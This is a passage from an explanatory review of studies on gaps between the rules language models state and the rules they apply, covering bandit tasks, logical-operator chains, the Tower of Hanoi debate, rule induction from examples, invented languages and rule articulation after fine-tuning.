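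A milder explanation is that the model did not treat infinity as a number. In its list of scores, it wrote "We'll explore these later" beside the untried buttons, as though they had no score yet. In that case, it misread its own table rather than ignoring it. Replacing infinity with a large ordinary number, such as 1,000, would help to show which happened. Either way, another of the paper's experiments shows that the untried buttons were the main source of trouble. When the researchers made the model press every button once at the start of each game, its results came close to those of the true UCB algorithm.

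### What training changed

The researchers then trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The models played bandit games, wrote their reasoning before each press, and received updates that made rewarded answers more likely. Before training, the 2-billion model had tried about 40 per cent of ten buttons by the end of a game. After 30,000 updates it tried roughly half of them, and an extra reward for pressing a new button raised this to about 70 per cent. Training also brought both models' rewards closer to what they would have earned by always pressing the best button.

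The small model also had a cruder habit of pressing whichever button appeared most often in the record of the game, even if its rewards were low. Training cut the share of such choices from 70 to 35 per cent when the record was short, but the habit largely remained when the record was long. The 27-billion-parameter model mostly lacked this habit, and its failures were greedy choices instead.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. They infer this from the trained models' better play, since they measured the gap only in the original 27-billion-parameter model. With another method, they trained the 2-billion-parameter model on records of the UCB algorithm's play. One version of the records included the written calculation, and the other listed only the buttons pressed. Models trained on either version did about as well as the algorithm. At least for this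 rule, a model can learn to act correctly without writing any of the reasoning.

In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the bandit test on two 7-billion-parameter models, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and a version they had trained to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan before searching for the answer. The test had three buttons and again used 64 games of 50 steps.

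| | Calculation points to the right button | Model then presses that button |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.7% of steps | 41.6% of those steps |
| Version trained to plan first | 16.5% of steps | 50.3% of those steps |

The team interprets this as a reduction of the knowing-doing gap. But with three buttons, a blind guess would be right a third of the time, both in identifying the right button and in pressing it. The score of 13.7 per cent is so far below a third that most of the replies probably contained no usable calculation, and neither model was far above chance when it acted. The models showed little knowledge that they could act on, and the gap was measured on about 440 steps for one model and 530 for the other.

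### Seven correct steps and a wrong answer

*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) introduces the Novel Operator Test, which requires almost no arithmetic, unlike the bandit test. A logical operator takes two values, each True or False, and returns one. The prompt gives the operator's complete four-row truth table and asks for the result of a chain of operations.

The test has nine operators. Four are familiar: AND, OR, IF-THEN and XOR (True when exactly one input is True). Another four are less common and have invented names. TARN, for example, is True only when both inputs are False. In (False TARN False) TARN False, the first operation gives True, so the second is True TARN False, which gives False. The ninth operator, ZENT, is XOR under an invented name, so the researchers could check whether a strange name alone causes errors. They wrote 50 problems for each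 operator at every chain length from one to ten operations and gave them to five models.

On chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 31 of 450 problems incorrectly. In all 31, it worked through the operations correctly and reached True, then gave its answer as False on the next line. Rao and colleagues also tested chains that mixed different operators, and 17 of Claude's 19 errors on these were of the same kind. When the researchers showed the 31 faulty replies to models in new conversations and asked what value the last step had produced, Claude answered correctly every time and GPT-4o 30 times.

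Unlike Gemma's errors, these can't be predicted by a simple rule. All 31 go in the same direction, which suggests a leaning towards False, but Claude answered True on most problems whose answer was True. The researchers reran the seven-operation problems at three temperature settings (temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token), and the mismatch appeared in about 6 per cent of runs at each setting. But of the 31 problems Claude had got wrong, only 46 per cent failed in the same way again, even at temperature 0. The researchers conclude that the failure is structural, but a steady error rate on changing problems looks more like an occasional slip than a second rule.

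The slips also did not increase with the length of the chain. Claude's accuracy on ZENT fell to 80 per cent at seven operations but returned to 100 per cent at eight. The researchers suggest that chains first become too long for the model to summarise reliably at seven operations, and that it becomes more careful beyond this length, but they did not test this.

A different kind of failure appeared in much shorter chains. With only two operations, GPT-4o got 36 per cent of the TARN problems right, far worse than guessing, and its replies averaged five tokens. With three operations, its replies averaged 321 tokens and it got 98 per cent right. The ordinary prompt asked for "only True or False", and GPT-4o mostly complied on the two-operation problems. When the researchers asked it to show its reasoning instead, its accuracy on a fresh set of two-operation problems rose from 33 to 100 per cent.

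The short replies contain no working to contradict, but they can still show which rule a model falls back on when it answers at once. Claude made 14 errors on two-operation problems with DREM, an operator that is True when its two inputs match, and all 14 were the answers AND would have given.

With only two possible answers, such a match could easily be an accident. AND is True only when all three inputs are True, so a model that simply leaned towards False would match it on most of its wrong answers. But DREM is also True when all three inputs are True, so such a model should get some of those problems wrong too. They make up a quarter of the problems whose answer is True. If errors fell evenly across the problems whose answer is True, the probability that none of the 14 errors would involve three True inputs is 0.75 to the power of 14, or about 2 per cent. So Claude probably did use AND,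 or something close to it, when it answered quickly.

Rao and colleagues tried to fix both kinds of failure with a template that had the model find the innermost operation, look up the matching row of the table, write the result, and use it in the next step. On two-operation TARN problems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 62 percentage points. On seven-operation problems, Claude's errors fell from 34 in 300 to none.

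The second result is surprising, because Claude had already been doing the lookups correctly. The template may have helped by putting the line for the final answer directly below the last result. If so, Claude had been going wrong between the last step and the answer. Researchers may learn little more about stronger models from this test, since GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3-mini, neither of them recent, scored at least 98 per cent for every group of operators on chains of six to ten operations.

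The researchers also found that one of their own results was false. When they limited replies to 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98 per cent on XOR but 44 per cent on ZENT, which has the same truth table. The model wrote longer replies for the unfamiliar name, and the limit cut them off before they reached an answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it scored 100 per cent on ZENT.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

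A public argument in 2025 also centered on whether a length limit could create a false failure. It began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which Apple researchers gave reasoning models four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

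A short method solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. To move *n* disks from peg A to peg C, move the top *n* − 1 to B, move the largest to C, and then move the *n* − 1 from B to C. Each move of *n* − 1 disks uses the same method. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each new disk roughly doubles its length.

The models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved small puzzles, did worse on larger ones, and solved none beyond a certain size. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models fail to use an algorithm even when they have one, which would be a case of having the rule and not applying it.

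In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), critics replied that the models had run out of space. Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and 15 disks need 32,767 moves, so a complete solution would have to use fewer than two tokens per move. When the critics instead asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The critics called the trial preliminary but took it as a sign that the models' reasoning was intact.

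The trial shows that the models can state the method, since writing a program for it is a way of stating it. It did not test whether they can carry the method out, because in this version a computer makes the moves. Shojaee and colleagues could accept this result. The two sides disagree about why a model that can write the method down fails to follow it to the end.

Lack of space does not fully explain the failures. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, which leaves about 60 tokens for each move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a later study of the same puzzle, set a limit of 30,000 tokens, found that none of the models' answers reached it, and concluded that the limit was not the main cause of failure. But an answer can also stay under the limit because the model stopped early. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models tend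 to write shorter, incomplete solutions once the puzzle passes a certain size.

A model could also fail through rare slips, even if it has enough space and follows the rule it states. Suppose it makes each move correctly 999 times in 1,000. Its chance of completing a 7-disk puzzle is then 0.999¹²⁷, or 88 per cent. The chance falls to 36 per cent for 10 disks and to 2 per cent for 12 disks, which need 4,095 moves. The success rate collapses although the model's skill at each move stays the same. Rare slips would also explain why giving the models the algorithm didn't help, if they already knew it. But slips would not explain why, as Shojaee and colleagues observed, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed.

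The first wrong move can help distinguish a slip from a different rule, because a model following a wrong version of the method would still make legal moves. For instance, the first move must put the smallest disk on the target peg if the number of disks is odd and on the spare peg if it is even. A model that reversed this rule could move the whole stack legally but finish on the wrong peg.

*BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, includes a case that looks quite different. A small model, Qwen3-4B, started the 7-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly, but at move 23 of 127 it tried to put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. It then made about 40 invalid moves and reported at move 63 that it had finished. *BeyondBench* classes this as a failure to keep track of where the disks were, which seems right. But the shortest 6-disk solution is also exactly 63 moves long, so the model may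 have been partly following the pattern of a puzzle it had seen before.

On this evidence, the Tower of Hanoi is a better test of how long a model can keep applying a rule than of whether it applies the rule it states. A single bandit choice tests the latter better, because the model only has to make one comparison between numbers already on the page.

### Noticing a condition and overriding it

Reasoning models can also go wrong by applying a familiar method to a problem it doesn't fit. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, took well-known problems and changed a condition so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one puzzle, the prompt described a pair of rabbits as "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. The reasoning model read this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated a growing population from the Fibonacci sequence, as in the classic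 version. A model without long reasoning answered correctly. In another puzzle, the prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but the reasoning model treated the sentence as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

The researchers assembled 164 such problems, 84 in mathematics and 80 puzzles. To separate models that missed a condition from models that noticed it and still went wrong, they had another language model read the first fifteen paragraphs of each answer and judge whether the condition had been noticed. Their main score counts only the answers that pass this check, a restriction similar to the potemkin rate's. The table compares Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model, with QwQ-32B, its reasoning counterpart, on altered problems from the AIME (an American school mathematics contest) and MATH500 (a collection of competition problems).

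| Problems | Model | Condition noticed | Right answers, all cases | Right answers, condition noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Qwen2.5-32B | 75.6% | 45.8% | 59.1% |
| AIME | QwQ-32B | 81.8% | 42.5% | 49.2% |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-32B | 70.4% | 40.9% | 56.0% |
| MATH500 | QwQ-32B | 71.4% | 34.8% | 47.6% |

QwQ noticed the conditions at least as often as Qwen2.5 but answered correctly less often when it had noticed them. Reasoning usually brought behaviour closer to the stated rule in the experiments with separate prompts, so this result is an exception. But the difference is 8 to 10 points, each score has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, and the test used only 34 AIME problems and 50 from MATH500.

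These scores also count wrong answers in which the model respected the new condition but made an ordinary mistake in hard mathematics. To find out whether models were returning to the old solution, Jang and colleagues measured whether each paragraph of reasoning was closer in content to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one. Accuracy fell little until about 40 per cent of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped steeply. In the wrong answers of reasoning models, that share increased as the reasoning went on. This measure is better evidence than the error rate that models used a different method, because it identifies the method.

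The stated rule is harder to identify here than in the bandit test. The rabbit model began with "permanently infertile", changed it to "temporarily infertile" in its reasoning, and then applied the changed version faithfully. Its behaviour contradicts the prompt and its own first reading but matches the last rule it wrote.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a study of models that receive conflicting instructions from sources with different authority, defines failures that help separate such cases. A model fails to resolve the conflict if it notices the relevant instructions in its reasoning but makes the wrong decision about which to follow. If it makes the right decision but doesn't carry it out in the answer, the study calls this a "response realization failure". By analogy, the rabbits belong with the unresolved conflicts and Claude's 31 chains with the failures of realization.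 Gemma's press of the green button falls somewhere between, since Gemma gave the untried buttons the highest scores but then stated that green's was the highest. Jang and colleagues' check covers only the opening paragraphs of an answer, so their score can't distinguish a model that talks itself out of a condition from one that keeps to it until the last line and then ignores it.

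## Classifying correctly from examples while stating the wrong rule

In most of the experiments described so far, the model got the rule from its training or from the prompt. When a prompt contains only labelled examples, the model has to find the rule itself. Researchers can then ask it to state the rule, label a new case, or both. Models are often better at labelling cases than at stating the rule. They may have a rule they can't put into words, or they may reach the labels in some other way.

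### Good rules, badly applied

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study, found mostly the opposite problem. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle, each with a few worked examples. The model had to work out which objects set off a machine (ACRE), translate commands in made-up words into sequences of colours (MiniSCAN), transform lists of numbers (List Functions) and transform small coloured grids (MiniARC).

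GPT-4 wrote candidate rules, and a program ran each one on the examples. The program kept the best rule and showed GPT-4 the examples that rule got wrong, so that GPT-4 could write better rules. This method is called iterative hypothesis refinement. The table compares the answers a program got by applying the resulting rules to new cases with the answers GPT-4 gave directly, without stating a rule.

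| Puzzle | Direct answers right | First stated rule, run by a program | Best rule after refinement, run by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0% | 78.2% | 82.5% |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7% | 77.0% | 93.3% |
| List Functions | 65.1% | 51.6% | 71.2% |
| MiniARC | 33.1% | 5.9% | 18.7% |

The researchers then asked the models to apply their own rules without the program. On MiniSCAN, the share of puzzles in which GPT-4 got every new case right fell from over 80 per cent to almost zero. The share of individual cases that Anthropic's Claude 2 got right fell from 41.2 to 4.0 per cent on MiniSCAN, but only from 79.2 to 75.8 per cent on ACRE and from 42.8 to 36.0 per cent on List Functions. The loss was greatest on MiniSCAN, which takes the most steps because its grammar rules have to be applied repeatedly to their own output. The models could simply have made slips in applying the rules, as in the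 Tower of Hanoi. Qiu and colleagues did not check whether a different rule would predict the wrong answers.

The last two rows of the table show the reverse mismatch. GPT-4's first stated rule did worse than its direct answers on List Functions, and far worse on MiniARC, where refining the rule did not close the gap. Some of the MiniARC gap arises because pictures are hard to describe in words. For one grid, people wrote that an object drops and any full row disappears, while GPT-4 listed conditions about neighbouring cells.

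However, the direct answers don't seem to come from a hidden rule. On MiniSCAN, GPT-4 answered 61.7 per cent of the new cases correctly but did not get all ten right in any of the 100 puzzles. If it had known the grammar in some puzzles, it should have got all ten right in some of them. On MiniARC, direct answering solved 13.8 per cent of the puzzles completely and refined rules solved 14.6 per cent, so the advantage of direct answers came from puzzles that GPT-4 got only partly right.

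### Answering a new case without the rule

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) focus on this mismatch in *MIRAGE*. Their hidden rules turn one list of digits into another, so that [A, B, C] might become [B + C, B + C, C]. After seeing five examples, a model either states the rule or gives the output for a new list, such as [11, 11, 7] for [3, 4, 7]. With lists of five digits, Claude 3.5 gave the right output 65 per cent of the time but the right rule only 22 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 58 per cent on outputs and 35 per cent on rules, and GPT-4 scored 63 and 58 per cent, so the gap varied widely between models.

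One output may be easier to guess than a whole rule, so the researchers tested for guessing by changing one of three examples so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.13 on rules and from 0.66 to 0.15 on outputs. Both fell by about three-quarters, which is good evidence that the model relied on the examples as much for outputs as for rules and wasn't just guessing. The tasks still aren't equally hard, because a wrong rule can give the right output for one list, but a stated rule has to be right for every list.

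Better evidence comes from asking GPT-4o to state its rule and then apply it. On a sample of these puzzles, it gave the right output 76 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 56 per cent when it applied its own stated rule. The rules were right 46 per cent of the time in both conditions. If GPT-4o had been using its stated rule all along, writing it down should not have lowered its output accuracy by 20 points. Chain of thought had a similar effect, with 50 per cent of the rules and 57 per cent of the outputs right. It narrowed the gap between rule and output accuracy mainly by making the outputs worse.

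Li and colleagues also added examples one at a time and found that models usually gave the right output before they could state the right rule. Even a perfect reasoner would do this, although Li and colleagues argue that a reasoner who relies on rules would need the rule first. For example, [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7] fits both [B + C, B + C, C] and [A + C, A + C, C]. Both rules turn [5, 5, 2] into [7, 7, 2], so someone who had seen only the first example and couldn't choose between the rules could still answer correctly. For the rules in their own study, Liu and colleagues calculated that it took a median of 7 to 21 examples, depending on the type of rule, to settle the answer to a single question, and 14 to 52 to settle the whole rule.

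The researchers argue that the models rely on examples close to the new case. They call two lists close if no digit differs by more than a set amount, as with [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7]. With five examples of five digits each, GPT-4o got 84 per cent of the outputs right when all the examples were close, 66 per cent when they were random, and 49 per cent when they were all far away. When a model given close examples got one case right, it could also get over 90 per cent of the nearest cases right, but only about half of the cases drawn from the whole range.

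This sort of answer still takes more than copying the neighbour's output. That output, [10, 10, 7], is wrong for [3, 4, 7], and the model got credit only if every digit was right. So GPT-4o must have inferred how changing the input changes the output, at least for similar inputs. A set of local rules that each work in a small region would describe its behaviour, but none of them would be the rule the researchers intended.

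### Forty-eight rules that the examples pin down

These studies did not establish whether the examples fit only one rule. Liu and colleagues addressed this by checking every alternative rule of the same type. Each item has seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and is labelled HELP or HURT. Under one rule, the label is HELP if attributes 1, 2 and 4 are each low or medium. Other rules require at least one of their conditions to hold (OR) or at least a certain number (m-of-K). Every rule has three or four conditions, and the other four attributes don't affect the label.

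The researchers made 48 rules, 16 of each type, and counted how many other rules of the same type still fit after each example. For the largest type, over 41,000 others typically still fit after five examples, and four after thirty. After 100 examples, only the true rule still fit in 47 of the 48 sets of examples, and after 200, in all 48. The counts leave out rules of other types, which might also fit. The prompt for stating the rule gave its type, but the prompt for predicting a label did not mention any type of rule.

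The four models were Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Small-24B, all without long reasoning. The table gives the range of their scores for each type of rule. Half the test items were HELP, so chance is 0.50.

| Type of rule | Direct prediction | Stated rule applied to the same items | Attributes listed (7.5 present on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.72–0.83 | 0.52–0.63 | 7.16–7.47 |
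| OR | 0.69–0.80 | 0.50–0.51 | 6.91–7.50 |
| m-of-K | 0.67–0.73 | 0.51–0.53 | 6.56–7.47 |

No model ever named exactly the attributes that mattered. The models listed nearly every attribute, although the prompt told them to list only the relevant ones. They also tended to allow too many levels for an attribute and, in m-of-K rules, to require too many conditions.

A stated rule can include every true condition and still score close to chance if it also includes false ones. Suppose a model states an AND rule with the three right conditions and adds that each of the four irrelevant attributes must have one of two levels. A HELP item meets each extra condition with probability 2/3, so it meets all four only 20 per cent of the time. The stated rule therefore labels every HURT item correctly but only a fifth of the HELP items, for a score of 0.60. Under an OR rule, the same mistake labels almost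 every item HELP, for a score of 0.50. A model whose stated rule scores near chance may therefore still have learned something it could state. For AND rules, Qwen gave the right levels for 70 per cent of the relevant attributes it listed.

### Testing the gap item by item

The researchers also compared the two methods on the same items, because average scores could differ if one set of test items was easier. Qwen predicted 84 items correctly that its stated rule got wrong, and the reverse was true of 18. They used McNemar's test, which leaves out items on which both methods were right or both wrong. If the two methods were equally accurate, each of the other 102 items would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 84 to 18 would occur about twice in 100 billion tries. The splits for the other three models were in the same direction, at 76 to 33, 86 to 34 and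 90 to 22. Across the four models, the stated rule gave the wrong answer on between 32 and 39 per cent of the items the model had predicted correctly.

The true odds are less extreme, because the items aren't independent. Each stated rule determines the labels for all the items in its concept, so a single bad rule can produce many of the 84 reversals. But the difference went in the same direction for all four models, and a bad sample of concepts is unlikely to explain that.

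The counts also give a rough idea of how well the stated rule describes the model's own behaviour, which matters more for articulation accuracy than whether the rule or the behaviour is correct. Because there are only two labels, the 102 items are exactly those on which Qwen's prediction and its stated rule disagree. The 84 reversals were 33 per cent of its correct predictions, so there were about 255 of those. If Qwen was about as accurate on these items as in the rest of the study, there were about 320 items, and its stated rule matched its own labels on about two-thirds of them, where guessing would match half. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) checks this directly by testing whether the rule GPT-4 reports would produce the labels GPT-4 has just given.

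### Supplying the rule, and asking for reasoning

When Liu and colleagues gave the models the true rule in the plainest format, accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.99 for one-word answers and between 0.81 and 1.00 when the models reasoned a little first. In most cases this was well above what the models achieved from examples. Mistral is an exception. On OR rules it scored 0.64 with the true rule and 0.69 from examples alone, which makes it doubtful that it had been applying the true rule without stating it.

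Reasoning did not reliably help the models find the rule. When the researchers asked for a few sentences of reasoning before the model stated its rule, the stated rule's score rose in five of the twelve combinations of model and rule type, fell in five and stayed the same in two. It never exceeded 0.59. Asking the model to criticise and correct its rule was no better. These models write short chains of thought at best, so the result is weak evidence about models trained to reason for thousands of tokens, which might check each attribute against the examples.

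In another condition, the prompt gave the relevant attributes and their levels as well as the examples. For AND and OR rules, the attributes and levels are the whole answer, and the models mostly copied them out correctly. The researchers then added one wrong level to each attribute. The examples contradicted the addition, but the share of fully correct rules fell in eleven of the twelve combinations, and for Mistral on OR rules it fell from 1.00 to 0.16. The models could have checked the levels against up to 200 examples but seem to have made little use of them. Some of the drop may come from the models deferring to the prompt, which presented the levels as facts about the rule.

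### Training a model to state the rule

The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,000 m-of-K rules. They trained one version only to state the rule behind a set of examples, and another to predict labels as well. The test rules used combinations of attributes absent from training, and the AND and OR rules were types the model had never trained on.

| Training | m-of-K: rule fully right | m-of-K: predictions right | AND and OR: rule fully right | AND and OR: predictions right |
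|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.72 and 0.66 |
| Stating only | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.95 and 0.96 | 0.50 and 0.51 |
| Stating and predicting | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 and 0.98 | 0.97 and 0.99 |

Before training, the small model predicted labels somewhat better than chance but never stated the rule correctly. After learning to state rules, it stated nearly all of them correctly but predicted labels only at chance. A program running its stated rules would have labelled almost every item correctly, so the model was not applying the rules it stated.

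A model that has seen only one kind of output in 3,000 training examples may have stopped giving useful one-word answers. If it now answers HELP to everything, it will score exactly 0.50 on a balanced test, whether it can no longer classify the examples or can only no longer express the classification in that format. Checking which labels it gave, or adding a few prediction examples to the prompt, would help distinguish these cases. The score alone is not enough to conclude that stating and predicting are separate abilities that compete for the same weights.

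Training on both tasks solved both, so the gap isn't a fixed limit of this kind of model. But the model may still not use the rule it states to make its predictions. The training rewarded both the true rule and the true labels, so the two outputs could agree because each is correct, without either depending on the other. No version of the model was trained only to predict, so it's unclear whether learning to state the rule contributed to the rise from 0.64 to 0.98. Sherburn and colleagues instead trained models to follow a rule and then asked them to state it.

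### What the correct labels may rest on

For the 48 rules, there is little evidence that the models know the correct rule, though these results are usually taken to show that they know it and can't state it. Under the AND rule, the answer is HELP only if three attributes are each low or medium, which makes 8 of the 27 possible combinations HELP and 19 HURT. A model that looks only at attribute 1, and answers HELP whenever it is low or medium, gets all the HELP items and 9 of the 19 HURT combinations right, so it scores 0.74 on a balanced test. Looking at two of the three attributes gives 0.89. On AND rules, Llama scored 0.73, Gemma 0.72, Mistral 0.77 and Qwen 0.83. They could have reached these scores with a rule that leaves out one or two of the three conditions.

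A model could also reach such scores by relying on similarity to the examples, since an item that shares most of its levels with earlier HELP items is more likely to be HELP. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) offers a method that might test for this. It gives a language model and several simple classifiers the same examples, then checks whether the model's labels are closer to those of a classifier that copies the nearest examples or one that learns by gradual adjustment. Running the same comparison on the 48 rules, using only items where similarity and the true rule give different labels, would show which of the two the models follow.

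Until then, the 48 rules don't clearly belong in the cell for rules that are applied but not stated. The stated rules were wrong, and the applied rules probably were too. No model came near 90 per cent agreement with the true rule, the threshold Sherburn and colleagues suggested. The study does show that the models made better use of the examples when predicting than when describing the rule.

A clearer case needs almost perfect predictions. On Mushroom, a public data set about real mushrooms, Qwen predicted 96 per cent of the labels correctly, while its stated rule got 67 per cent right. But the data are old and widely copied, so Qwen may have learned about them in training. On MONK-1, a standard test problem with three relevant attributes, Qwen and Llama both predicted 81 per cent correctly, while their stated rules performed at chance. Llama listed only 1.8 attributes on average for MONK-1,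 so its error was not the usual one of listing too many.

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) uses two-dimensional problems, so readers can draw the boundary that a rule implies and compare it with the data. In 6 of 20 tasks, both the predictions and the model's explanation matched the data. In 4 others, the predictions largely matched but the explanation implied a different boundary. Neither matched in the remaining 10. The explanation was therefore wrong in 4 of the 10 tasks where the predictions followed the pattern, though the comparisons were made by eye.

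### Learning invented languages

Psychologists have long studied a similar gap by teaching people small invented languages. The learners can often judge new sentences without being able to explain how. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) ran three such experiments on GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, then asked the models what patterns they had noticed.

In one experiment, the models read short texts with nine invented nouns and then had to give the plurals of six new nouns. In one version, five of the nine nouns formed their plural with *-ka* and each of the other four had its own ending. GPT-4o used *-ka* for the new nouns 41.7 per cent of the time but did not identify it as the regular ending in any of 15 runs. The o3-mini model used it 75.6 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for human adults in the original experiment, and identified it in 10 runs. GPT-4o's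 results are weak evidence of a rule it can't state, because it used *-ka* only about two times in five. When only three of the nine nouns took *-ka*, its use of the ending fell to 5 per cent. The 15 runs also used only three orderings of the texts, and repeated runs at temperature 0 are nearly identical, so they probably provide little more evidence than three runs would.

The next language had sentences of two phrases, each made of a marker word and a content word. Each marker went with only one class of content words. After seeing 24 correct sentences, the models judged 96 new ones, half of them faulty. The o3-mini model rejected nearly all of them. When asked why, it said in many runs that it had accepted only sentences that exactly matched an example. Here the model stated the rule it applied, but that rule was wrong for the language.

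GPT-4o accepted about 60 per cent of the correct sentences and none of the faulty ones, including those whose only fault was a marker paired with the wrong class of word. Yet its explanations did not identify which markers went with which words, and it failed to correct sentences with that fault. Ma and Xu interpret its explanations as matching its judgements, since it picked up the simple patterns but missed the pairings. However, its rejection of every faulty sentence suggests that it did track the pairings. If so, this is the best candidate in their experiments for a rule applied but not stated. It could also have rejected those sentences without using word classes, by accepting only sentences that closely resembled the 24 examples. That method would reject every wrong pairing, but also many correct sentences.

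In the remaining experiment, the models judged strings of letters from one of two artificial grammars and learned after each judgement whether they were right. Both models improved with practice. They did better on the simpler grammar, both in judging strings and in answering questions about its rules. The comparison with people is loose, because people answered multiple-choice questions and the models wrote their own answers. People also had to remember the strings, whereas the models could still read all 120 of them, with the right answers, while answering the questions.

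## Whether models can state the rules they were trained to follow

When a model learns a rule from examples, researchers have to work out afterwards which rule it applies. They can avoid part of this problem by choosing a rule, training the model until its answers follow it, and then asking the model to state the rule. Sherburn and colleagues did this in 2023 with OpenAI's models of the time, and even a model that labelled almost every string correctly couldn't explain its labels. Later experiments found models that could describe what they had learned in training, although the description never appeared in their training data.

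### Labelling strings and explaining the labels

Most rules in the ArticulateRules benchmark are templates such as "contains the word W", which give a new rule for each word. A model is given a list of labelled strings. It then labels another string, picks which of two written rules fits the list, or states the rule in its own words.

The altered strings help define the rule for both the model and the researcher, so when the models learned from the prompt alone, the researchers altered half of the examples. Under the rule "contains the word 'card'", for instance, a string containing "cardinal" was labeled False. The new string was altered in a way that none of the examples showed, which made it harder to succeed with a looser version of the rule.

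Each prompt had 64 examples, and the researchers scored each model on the three templates whose ordinary strings it labelled best.

| Model | Ordinary strings labelled correctly | Altered strings labelled correctly | Right rule chosen from two | Right rule stated freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie (13 billion parameters) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
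| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

The last column covers 96 attempts per model. Curie stated the rule correctly in 1 of them, GPT-3 in 7 and GPT-4 in 69. GPT-3 labelled strings nearly as well as GPT-4 but did no better than guessing when it had to choose between two rules. This is good evidence that GPT-3 applied a rule it couldn't state. Sherburn and colleagues think some of GPT-4's success may come from OpenAI having trained it to follow instructions, since the GPT-3 models had learned only to continue text.

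### What further training did to GPT-3

On most templates, GPT-3 labelled too few strings correctly for the researchers to conclude that it applied the intended rule. They fine-tuned it on 300 ordinary problems, kept ten templates on which it then made no mistakes, and fine-tuned it again on 500 problems with altered strings. For all ten templates, it then labelled more than 90 per cent of both ordinary and altered strings correctly, but it never stated the rule correctly in 200 attempts.

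Each problem still came with 32 labelled examples, and the words in the rules changed from one problem to the next. So the training made GPT-3 better at applying whatever rule the examples in the prompt followed, rather than storing one particular rule in the weights.

GPT-3 beat chance on six of the ten templates when choosing between two written rules, but it chose correctly only 8 per cent of the time for "does not start with the word W" and 17 per cent for "does not contain the word W". Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, so GPT-3 must have systematically preferred the wrong option. Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model may choose the option most similar to the example strings. That tendency, or a bias against sentences with "not" in them, could produce such scores whatever rule the model was applying.

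The researchers then trained GPT-3 on 500 correct explanations, each time leaving out the template they would test it on. When GPT-3 had to state the rule in its own words, it still never got it right for seven of the ten templates. It was right 40 per cent of the time for strings with two given words in sorted order, 15 per cent for strings with a given word and a digit, and 5 per cent for strings with a single given word. Training helped more on the multiple-choice version. With two templates held out at a time, GPT-3 beat chance on nine of the ten and scored above 90 per cent on four.

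GPT-3's wrong statements often contained the right word. For "ends with 'sharp'", it answered that the string contained "sharp" and a noun. For "contains 'broke'", it answered that "broke" was the fourth word and had no capital letter. GPT-3 had evidently identified the relevant word but described its role wrongly. Nine templates are also a narrow basis for learning to explain rules, and the small Qwen model that Liu and colleagues trained on 3,000 rules did learn to state new ones.

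It is also uncertain how closely GPT-3 followed the intended rules. The researchers left one kind of alteration out of training and then tested the model on it. Accuracy exceeded 90 per cent for all ten templates with inserted instructions, but for only six with spaces inside words and three with formatting marks such as asterisks. The rule the model applied was therefore probably close to the intended one but not identical. This difference doesn't make the model's statements accurate, because none of the hundreds that the researchers read by hand described its behaviour better than the intended rule did.

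A language model processes text in a series of layers. Sherburn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning may have done little more than add a simple classifier at the end, which turns the final layer's activations into True or False. Because this classifier would play no part in writing sentences, fine-tuning would have given GPT-3 nothing to report. The idea is plausible because GPT-3 already labelled 97 per cent of strings correctly for "contains the word W" before any fine-tuning, so earlier layers may already have computed most of what the classifier needed. The hypothesis also implies that models should be better able to report what training has stored in earlier layers.

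### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, got much better results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one of their five tasks, the training data gave only distances between a city identified by a code, such as "City 50337" (Paris), and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. After training on about 5,000 examples for each of five coded cities, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56 per cent of the time. The prompt contained no distances, and the model wrote no reasoning before it answered.

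| Training data | What the model had to state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from unnamed cities | The city's name | GPT-3.5 right 56% of the time |
| Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names | Each function's definition | GPT-3.5 right for most simple functions, weak on more complex ones |
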